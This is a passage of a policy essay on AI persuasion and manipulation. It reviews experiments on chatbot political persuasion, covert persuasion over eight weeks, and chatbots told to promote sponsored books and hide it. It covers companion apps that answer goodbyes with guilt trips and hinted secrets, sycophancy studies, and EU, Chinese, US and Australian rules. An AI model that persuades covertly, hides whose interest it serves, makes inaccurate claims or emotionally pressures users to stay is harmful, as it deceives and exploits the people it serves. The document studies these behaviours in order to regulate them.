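Cigarette consumption per adult had been falling for almost two decades before the tobacco treaty, while the world formula market is many times larger than it was in 1981. Sales are a fairer test of the treaty, which aims to reduce use, than of the Code, which does not try to end formula feeding, although critics can cite the market's growth as evidence that the Code failed. Formula sales also depend on the number of births, how many mothers have paid jobs and what families can afford, all of which have changed since 1981.

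World totals also combine products that the laws treat differently. In the Philippines, infant formula sales fell slightly while toddler milk sales grew by about half. This is consistent with the law holding back formula, which it covered most firmly, while companies built up toddler milk, though the falling birth rate may also have played a part. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that the restrictions had no effect.

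## How AI systems persuade, and how that differs from advertising

Researchers still argue about what the tobacco treaty achieved because they cannot randomly assign countries to ban cigarette advertising. With chatbots, they can randomly assign people to have a conversation, so there is good evidence on how far one conversation changes an opinion, but much less on the effects of months of ordinary use.

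### One conversation

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk by text with a chatbot that researchers have told to argue for it, and then rate it again. A control group talks about something else or has no conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups, in percentage points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 AI models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than through a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of its effect remained.

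*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The study recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI models also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, by 5.9 points.

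The AI also outperformed the canvassers at fundraising. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21p and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7p.

The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

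### Facts, speed and accuracy

The AI models were more persuasive than the human debaters largely because they said more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

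The 2025 trial tested what a developer could do to make a model more persuasive:

- Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points.
- Giving the model personal information about the user added 0.4 points on average, and never more than 1.
- Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.
- Using a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. That put it level with a much larger version of GPT-4o from August 2024.

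The most effective of these methods also made the models' claims less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of model and method, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a by-product, since telling one model to make things up produced more falsehoods but did not make it more persuasive. A rule against false statements would be worth having for its own sake, but this result suggests it would not make chatbots much less persuasive.

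### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People rarely spend fourteen minutes arguing with a machine about housing policy, so for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working chatbot with web search and voice and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation.

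Eight weeks of this shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The effect on a broader index of opinion was small but statistically significant. A comparison group used the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which shifted support by 21 points.

Part of the reason was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks only a third of the targeted users had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested topics to discuss. Even then, 40% never saw the subject mentioned. Among the users the arguments did reach, the researchers estimate that opinions moved only about a fifth as much as those of people in the open conversation, perhaps because remarks made in passing are less persuasive. The covert arguments had a median length of 54 words per conversation,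 compared with 212 in the open one.

Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch, as xAI was in May 2025 when its chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

This is good evidence against the fear that a chatbot could quietly change a country's politics through its instructions alone. But Velez and colleagues used restrained instructions, did not train the model to persuade, and studied only one issue. The result also carries over poorly to selling, because conversations rarely give a chatbot a chance to bring up politics, while a user who asks which mattress to buy gives it a chance to promote one.

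### Advertising and selling inside chatbots

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ad service, which was available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ad sales were running at $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. OpenAI says advertising helps pay for the free version, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) promotes ChatGPT to advertisers as the place "where decisions take shape".

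*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages, and the system then holds an auction and shows a sponsored placement. This is still an advertisement next to an answer. It would be a bigger change if the answer itself promoted products.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, compared chatbot persuasion with conventional search advertising. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the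 researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. When they also told it to hide the promotion, 40.7% did, and only 15% of users reported noticing any bias.

It is less clear that these readers were worse off. They were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points, compared with one point in the search group. But books are cheap, and people mostly know what they like to read. Being steered towards a bad loan could cost far more, and the experiment didn't test that.

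Advertising has also reached AI agents, which search and buy on a person's behalf, so the person who pays may never see the advertisement. *Ads for Agents* (2026) looked for five kinds of disclosure, including a sponsored label and the advertiser's identity, in advertisements that software tools return to agents. Only four advertisements provided four of the five.

### Companion chatbots and the goodbye

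Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertisements, so they generally earn more when people use them longer. Many users say goodbye before they leave, so the app can detect when they are about to go.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you") and others hinted at a secret. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

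The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults after a fifteen-minute chat. People who got an ordinary goodbye stayed another 16 seconds on average. Those whose chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say stayed 98 seconds and sent more than 14 times as many messages. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement.

Another minute and a half is a small harm, and most people who replied also repeated that they were leaving. The study provides little evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the tactics made people more likely to want to quit the app, so companies have some reason to avoid the cruder ones.

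### What researchers have measured and what people allege

Researchers have measured changes in opinion, inaccurate claims, steered purchases, prolonged chats and some effects of flattery. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which chatbots that took the user's side in a quarrel made the user less willing to repair the relationship. Users trusted these chatbots more and rated them more highly than ones that pushed back.

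The most serious claims rest on individual cases. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) lists several, including those of a Belgian man who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot and a husband who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend. In Florida, a mother sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged her teenage son to harm himself before his suicide. The parties reported a settlement in principle in January 2026, so no court ruled on whether the chatbot caused his death.

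Emotional dependence falls between the two. Laboratory studies can measure whether people want to return to a chatbot after one session, but wanting to return is far from being unable to stop. A chatbot may also attract people who were already isolated, and De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness. Separating these effects would take studies that follow users for months or years. Illness from smoking took decades to appear, so the lack of measured harm from a product this new is only weak reassurance.

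### Chatbots compared with cigarettes and formula

An inspector can tell whether a shop is selling cigarettes, but a general-purpose model can persuade with the same abilities it uses to explain a contract or teach history. Governments therefore could not list the persuasive models and regulate only those. A limit based on size would also miss many persuasive models, since a small model trained to persuade can match a much larger one.

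Most formula and tobacco advertising is public, which helped California prove its case against R.J. Reynolds. A chatbot's conversation is private, like a mothercraft nurse's visit. The Code keeps those nurses out of the health system, but few governments would want to keep chatbots out of private life. A covert campaign has to appear somewhere in the chatbot's answers, as Velez and colleagues point out, so outsiders can look for it. But their chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the targeted users' conversations, so an outsider would have to ask the right questions or read a great many answers.

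A cigarette packet carries the same words for every buyer, so a government can ban the word "light". A chatbot writes a new message each time, so regulators have no fixed text to approve in advance. Personal data added very little in the 2025 trial, although people often assume that the danger lies in messages tailored to someone's personality. The chatbot gained more from being able to answer objections and keep supplying arguments. Formula companies' baby clubs, which time their emails to a baby's age, are closer to the old idea of targeting than to this kind of exchange.

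The largest difference between AI persuasion and advertising is intent. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive and paid for the advertising. In the 2025 trial, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, and nothing in their results suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive. Flattery can arise in a similar way, when developers train a model on the answers users prefer. Even companion chatbots that cling to users may have learned to do so from fiction in their training data, though a company that profits from the habit has less excuse for leaving it in place. The tobacco treaty's test of "aim, effect or likely effect" would cover all of these cases, whereas a rule requiring proof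 of intent would miss most of them.

The effects also differ in how easily people can undo them. Returning to breastfeeding or giving up cigarettes is hard, whereas most of the opinion change in the experiments wore off within months. That counts in favour of lighter rules on political persuasion, although a vote or purchase made in the meantime stands. This reasoning does not extend to AI companions, where the concern is repeated use.

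### Persuasion that helps

Some persuasion by AI benefits people. Across nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than their open conversation about basic income had. Persuasion also led to the donations to Save the Children.

Some babies need formula, and the Code leaves health workers to advise on which ones. Persuasion has no equivalent of the health worker. Supplying a lot of relevant evidence corrects conspiracy theories, but it is also the method that works best for political campaigns. A regulator who allowed only helpful persuasion would have to decide which beliefs are false, which is manageable for the claim that the moon landings were staged but would be improper for views on basic income.

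A safer test is whether the chatbot hides whose interest it serves. A health service's chatbot that openly tries to persuade people to get vaccinated would pass. A chatbot that recommends a particular formula because the manufacturer is paying, and presents this as neutral advice, would fail even if the formula were good.

### What a rule would have to detect

Users will not notice most of this persuasion, so an enforcement system that relies on complaints would miss it. A single answer is also poor evidence of it. A sponsored book may be the best choice for a particular reader, and a chatbot may mention basic income because the user asked about poverty.

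The evidence of persuasion is in a chatbot's pattern of behaviour. In the book experiment, sponsored titles made up a fifth of the catalogue but 61% of the choices. A regulator would need to know which products a company is paid to promote and how often its chatbot recommends them compared with a neutral version. For companion apps, the regulator would need to know how the chatbot responds when a user says goodbye, which De Freitas and colleagues could check from outside the company. Side effects of training are harder to detect because there may be no instruction to find. The regulator would have to compare a model's behaviour before and after an update, including how often it flatters users or makes false claims.

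### Whether disclosure is enough

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot, with or without a prominent label. About 98% knew it was an AI even without the label. Labels on written messages did no better in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). The older evidence is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes experiments in which people rated an argument as less convincing when they thought an AI had written it.

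Disclosing the purpose works better, at least in politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and the effect halved. Orchinik and Rand (2026) got a similar result in two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They gave participants only a short warning that a chatbot can be instructed to persuade and may present one side.

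| What people learned | Subject | Effect without disclosure | Effect with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI | British policies | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| The chatbot's goal and instructions | British policies | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Chatbots can have a motive to persuade | American politics | 8.4 points | About half as much |
| Some products are sponsored, with labels | E-books | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% (not a significant change) |
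| The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | Personal quarrels | Users feel they were in the right | No significant change |

The last two rows are a problem for any rule that relies on labels. In the book experiment, people knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain titles, and more than half chose one anyway. In the study of quarrels, the warning made people trust the chatbot less without making them any more willing to apologise. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels give a false sense of protection.

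One possible explanation is that a warning helps people defend an opinion they already hold, and someone choosing a novel or hearing that they were right has nothing to defend. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results count against this, because they found no sign that their disclosure worked better on people who initially opposed the policy. Warnings might also weaken helpful persuasion, such as a chatbot correcting a false belief about vaccines. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future work.

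The researchers in both political experiments also knew the chatbot's purpose and described it truthfully. A company that had told its chatbot to hide a sponsor would have a strong incentive to leave that out of the disclosure.

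## The rules on manipulative AI that exist in 2026

One of the most common legal duties on chatbots is to tell people that they are talking to an AI, though disclosure hardly weakens the AI's influence. The European Union and China go further and prohibit some manipulation of adults as well as children. The EU's ban applies only where the harm is significant, and China's covers only services that offer an ongoing emotional relationship. American and Australian rules deal mostly with suicide risk and with what chatbots may say to minors.

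### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that are illegal outright. Its first item, in force since February 2025, covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The European Commission has published guidelines on how to read it. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, a regulator has to establish all of the following:

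- A company put the AI system on the market or into service, or someone used it.
- The system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique had the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. It must have appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision, and led to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour caused significant harm to that person or to others, or was reasonably likely to.
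- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm.

The requirement about techniques is the easiest part of the EU prohibition to meet. A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes past too quickly to notice, and a manipulative one exploits a bias, a psychological weakness or a difficult situation. A company can't defend itself by showing that the user knew about a technique they could not resist. The EU's concept is broader here than that of Carroll and colleagues, who require the victim to be at least partly unaware.

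The Commission reads the article to mean that a system can break the rule even if neither its developer nor the company using it meant to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully". The phrase "objective or effect" works much like the tobacco treaty's "aim, effect or likely effect". The ban does not apply if the result was incidental and the company took suitable precautions, or if a chatbot misleads people through hallucination (making up facts by mistake) and the provider had warned them that this can happen. The second exception could matter a good deal, because chatbots told to persuade with facts tend to make more false claims, and a company could describe these as hallucinations and point to the small print under the chat window.

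Regulators could prove distortion by experiment, as researchers did when they compared a chatbot promoting sponsored books with an ordinary search page. Most cases would fail on the requirement of significant harm. The guidelines cover physical, psychological and financial harm. Whether the harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether effects accumulate. Being steered into a ruinous loan might count, but buying the wrong book would not. A case against a companion chatbot that delays users when they try to say goodbye would have to rest on the cumulative effect of many conversations.

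The Commission's examples suggest that it does not want to apply the ban broadly. According to *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, companion systems designed to increase user engagement are unlikely to cause significant harm if they avoid manipulation and deception. The same list includes systems that use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Those techniques are still hidden, so the systems are legal because they do not cause harm.

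Political persuasion fits the article poorly. Under the guidelines, a technique can count if it influences opinions and values, but a changed opinion on basic income is not a physical, psychological or financial injury. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political profiling could significantly affect citizens without causing them "significant harm" in the Act's sense.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The tests for distortion and harm are the same as in Article 5(1)(a), and neither provision requires intent. The guidelines' examples include a toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges, a therapy chatbot that pushes expensive medical products on people with cognitive disabilities, and software that targets poor postcodes with predatory loans. Article 5(1)(b) does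 not list loneliness or grief as vulnerabilities. A company that exploited them could still break Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator would have to identify a banned technique.

National market surveillance authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce these bans, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot was imposed under data protection law, and the regulator did not have to show that the chatbot had manipulated anyone. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million because the company had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks.

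### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

European consumer law already covers a lot of commercial manipulation, and it sets a lower threshold. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, an authority needs to show only that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. A chatbot that recommended a mattress and hid that the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation would probably break this law. The average-consumer standard works less well when a chatbot writes a different message for each person.

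On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. It is not yet law. The Parliament and the member states' governments have still to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after the act takes effect (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The rules would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

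Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU's Digital Services Act already contains a similar ban, but only for online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. An annex lists ten deceptive designs, or "dark patterns", that would always be illegal, including fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to this list without a new law. That is a sensible answer to the problem tobacco regulators faced when companies replaced the word "light" with a colour. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this power but want it to cover offline practices too. The proposal would also prohibit any conduct that undermines compliance with the act's digital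 chapter.

It is less certain that a chatbot's words would count as part of an "interface". A companion that makes someone feel guilty for leaving arguably pressures them to reverse a decision, but the drafters seem to have had buttons and pop-ups in mind. But under Article 3(3), continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so a company could break consumer law by manipulating someone into staying, even if that person buys nothing.

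Addictive design faces weaker restrictions than dark patterns. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions, if a company designed them to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen that they would. The company may keep the features but must let users turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that this leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies test and profit from. The Commission had considered making companies switch the features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer's experience. However, 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

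An off switch is probably a weak remedy for a companion chatbot. Someone attached to a companion is unlikely to look for a setting that makes it less attentive. The warning labels that failed in the study of personal quarrels also relied on users to protect themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will treat the switch as a defence when the feature is manipulative enough to break Article 10. The proposal doesn't make clear how the two articles apply together.

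The act would also change who counts as vulnerable. The present directive refers to infirmity, age or credulity. The new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognising that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A recently bereaved user would probably qualify. Ordinary loneliness might not be grave enough, though Domínguez de Olazábal lists it, with exhaustion and money worries, among the things that change how people respond to commercial pressure.

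Articles 26 and 27 cover AI agents that make contracts for consumers. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, Dolejš's article in a Czech technology magazine, explains that a consumer would have to choose one of three settings on first use: approve every contract, approve only some kinds (such as those above a set price), or let the agent act alone. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show the price and the seller's identity. The law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, says the accompanying duty to inform consumers should stop these tools becoming "double agents". Such a duty is needed because advertisements aimed at AI agents disclose so little.

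The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements, and national authorities could impose their own fines. But the act covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so a political party's persuasive chatbot would fall outside it.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's internet regulator published draft measures on "human-like" AI services in December 2025. The regulator and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, said the measures aim to curb emotional dependency on companion bots.

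China's rules on AI companions apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules do not cover customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research if they involve no such interaction.

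Within that scope, these are the most direct rules on manipulative AI in any of the regimes. Providers must not:

- excessively cater to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' real relationships;
- use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions;
- design a service to replace real social interaction or control users' psychology;
- obstruct a user who asks to leave by continuing the interaction.

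The last of these matches the tactic that De Freitas and colleagues found on five companion apps. The first covers flattery, which no European rule mentions by name. A provider must also make clear that the user is talking to an AI. The provider must display a reminder of this if the user shows signs of dependence, and another for every two hours of continuous use.

It is unclear whether the ban on emotional manipulation requires harm. In Latham & Watkins' version, the unreasonable decisions must harm the user's rights and interests. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), a translation on a Chinese government website, lists inducing unreasonable decisions and infringing users' rights as separate items. Neither version mentions intent. The words "excessively" and "unreasonable" are vague enough to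 leave officials a great deal of discretion.

Children get stronger protection. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or family member, and need a guardian's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. Minors must use a separate mode with time limits and parental controls. If a user of any age appears to be at risk of suicide, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact, so users must supply these contacts' details when they register. Some people may avoid confiding in a chatbot because the provider could contact their family.

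The regulator checks some of this before anyone complains. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. App stores must confirm that a provider has done this before listing its app. The fines are much smaller than Europe's, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even where someone has been harmed, but officials can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

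The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures, arguing that they should define key concepts better, distinguish the duties of direct and indirect providers, and consider users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the draft with the laws of New York and California, and argues that American legislators let adults decide what kind of artificial intimacy they want and step in only for extremes such as suicide, while China builds social values into the product's design. This contrast is fair but incomplete, because the Chinese measures also forbid content that promotes "historical nihilism" or breaches "socialist core values". A government that wanted to adopt only the rules on dependence would have to separate them from the rules on political speech.

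### American states

New York was the first US state to put a law on AI companions into effect, in November 2025. Operators must have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thinking and referring the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users, at the start and at least every three hours in a long conversation, that they are not talking to a person. The state attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

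California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026. An operator must disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish its procedure for handling suicidal users. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. Neither state's law restricts manipulation of an adult who knows that the companion is an AI.

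Many other states followed. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states this year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed legislation, and ten of the new laws had specific provisions for minors. JCOTS doubts that states should regulate companion chatbots separately, because people also confide in general-purpose chatbots, which can do the same kind of harm. It wants legislators to target design features, such as flattery and prolonged conversations, and to make companies release more information. It concedes that there is little evidence so far that such features generally cause harm across the population.

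Lawsuits put pressure on AI companies that the statutes do not. By November 2025, according to JCOTS, OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that the eight accuse OpenAI of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. The allegations are still untested, and OpenAI says it has built protections for different age groups and wants to work with states on policy. The states' central claim is about how OpenAI described ChatGPT, so they may be able to win without proving that it manipulated a particular user.

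A December 2025 U.S. executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and called for a single national framework. The order cannot itself overturn state laws, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. The order made an exception for "child safety protections", and JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors for that reason. This may help explain why American chatbot laws protect children more than adults.

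### Australia's online safety code

Australia covers chatbots through codes on material unsuitable for children. Industry associations write the codes, which become enforceable when the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online regulator, registers them. The rules for companion chatbots have applied since March 2026. Providers must keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, using age checks where necessary. Companies that fail to comply risk a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

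The tobacco companies also wrote their own 2001 marketing standards, but no regulator could reject or enforce them. In Australia, the commissioner can refuse to register a weak code and write a binding standard instead.

The code contains little about manipulation. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, groups Australia with Britain, California and New York as places that mainly regulate particular categories of content. A chatbot that made a teenager feel guilty for logging off, without mentioning sex or self-harm, would be hard to fit into any of those categories.

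### International texts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's members. Parties must protect people's ability to form opinions freely and, where appropriate, make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The convention's duties apply mainly to public authorities. Each government can choose whether to apply its principles directly to private companies or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The convention sets no penalties and does not ban any particular manipulative practice.

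The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. The General Assembly gave it no power to make binding rules. UN agencies have also issued a joint statement on AI and children's rights. Like the Code, the statement is advisory, but governments did not vote on it.

### What the companies promise

The main AI companies have their own rules on manipulation. In its document on how Claude models should behave, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude tries to influence people in ways they would be upset to discover. That is close to the test of whether a chatbot hides whose interest it serves. When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in the app. Outsiders can't easily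 check whether the companies keep to these rules, because the evidence is in their training data and advertising systems.

Companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the serious risks they test for before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories in its main safety framework and said it would address the problem through its usage rules. Five months later Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework.

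The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 covered safety testing, security and severe risks, but included no rule on manipulating users. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess whether their most advanced models create a risk of harmful manipulation, and to reduce that risk if necessary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which gives them a reason to follow it. The code focuses on the manipulation of large populations and important decision-makers, and gives less attention to one user's dependence on an AI companion.

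JCOTS is sceptical of relying on companies' voluntary commitments, which it says were largely ineffective for social media. In 2025, the World Health Assembly reached the same conclusion about formula marketing.

### Where the rules agree and differ

The regimes are most similar on disclosure, minors and crisis response. They differ on how far to protect adults and what a regulator has to prove. Intent matters less than the word "manipulation" suggests, because European law also covers effects, and the American and Australian rules mostly require companies to follow specified procedures or block specified kinds of content.

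| | EU | China | California and New York | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | Required unless obvious | Required, with reminders for dependent users | Required in New York; in California if users could be misled | Not the code's subject |
| Minors | Ban on exploiting age, if harm is significant | No virtual partners or relatives; separate mode | California: breaks and limits on sexual content | No sexual or self-harm material |
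| Suicide risk | No specific duty in the AI Act | Intervene and contact family or emergency contact | Refer to crisis services | Keep harmful material from children |
| Manipulation of adults | Banned if harm is significant; consumer law covers sales | Dependence and emotional manipulation banned in companion services | No specific ban | Largely outside the code |
| Proof of intent | Not needed | Not mentioned | Not needed | Not needed |
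| Proof of harm | Significant harm, actual or likely, under the AI Act; not under consumer law | Unclear for manipulation; not needed for dependence | Only when individuals sue in California | Not needed |
| Highest fine | 7% of worldwide turnover | About $30,000 | New York: $15,000 a day | A$49.5 million |

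## Whether states could agree on an international instrument for manipulative AI

No state or UN body appears to have formally proposed an international instrument on manipulative AI. The closest effort is a coalition of about twenty countries working on shared standards and voluntary commitments for children's use of AI. An agreement that also protected adults has no obvious sponsor.

### What governments and UN bodies have asked for

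António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for an "AI Child Safety Pledge" when he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site relaying Reuters, companies would have to prove a system safe before giving children access to it, stop their systems generating sexualised images of children, and ensure that a chatbot hands over to a person if a child shows signs of a crisis. Guterres compared this with the checks on medicines and toys. The Dialogue's agenda did not include drafting a treaty.

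The next day, France, Spain and Kenya launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* lists 17 countries, including Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea, and says technology companies are also members. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) adds Malta. Neither list includes the United States or China.

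UNICEF helped launch the coalition. According to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the coalition will help governments compare what works and turn "isolated efforts into common standards". It promised guidance and shared evidence but did not ask for a treaty.

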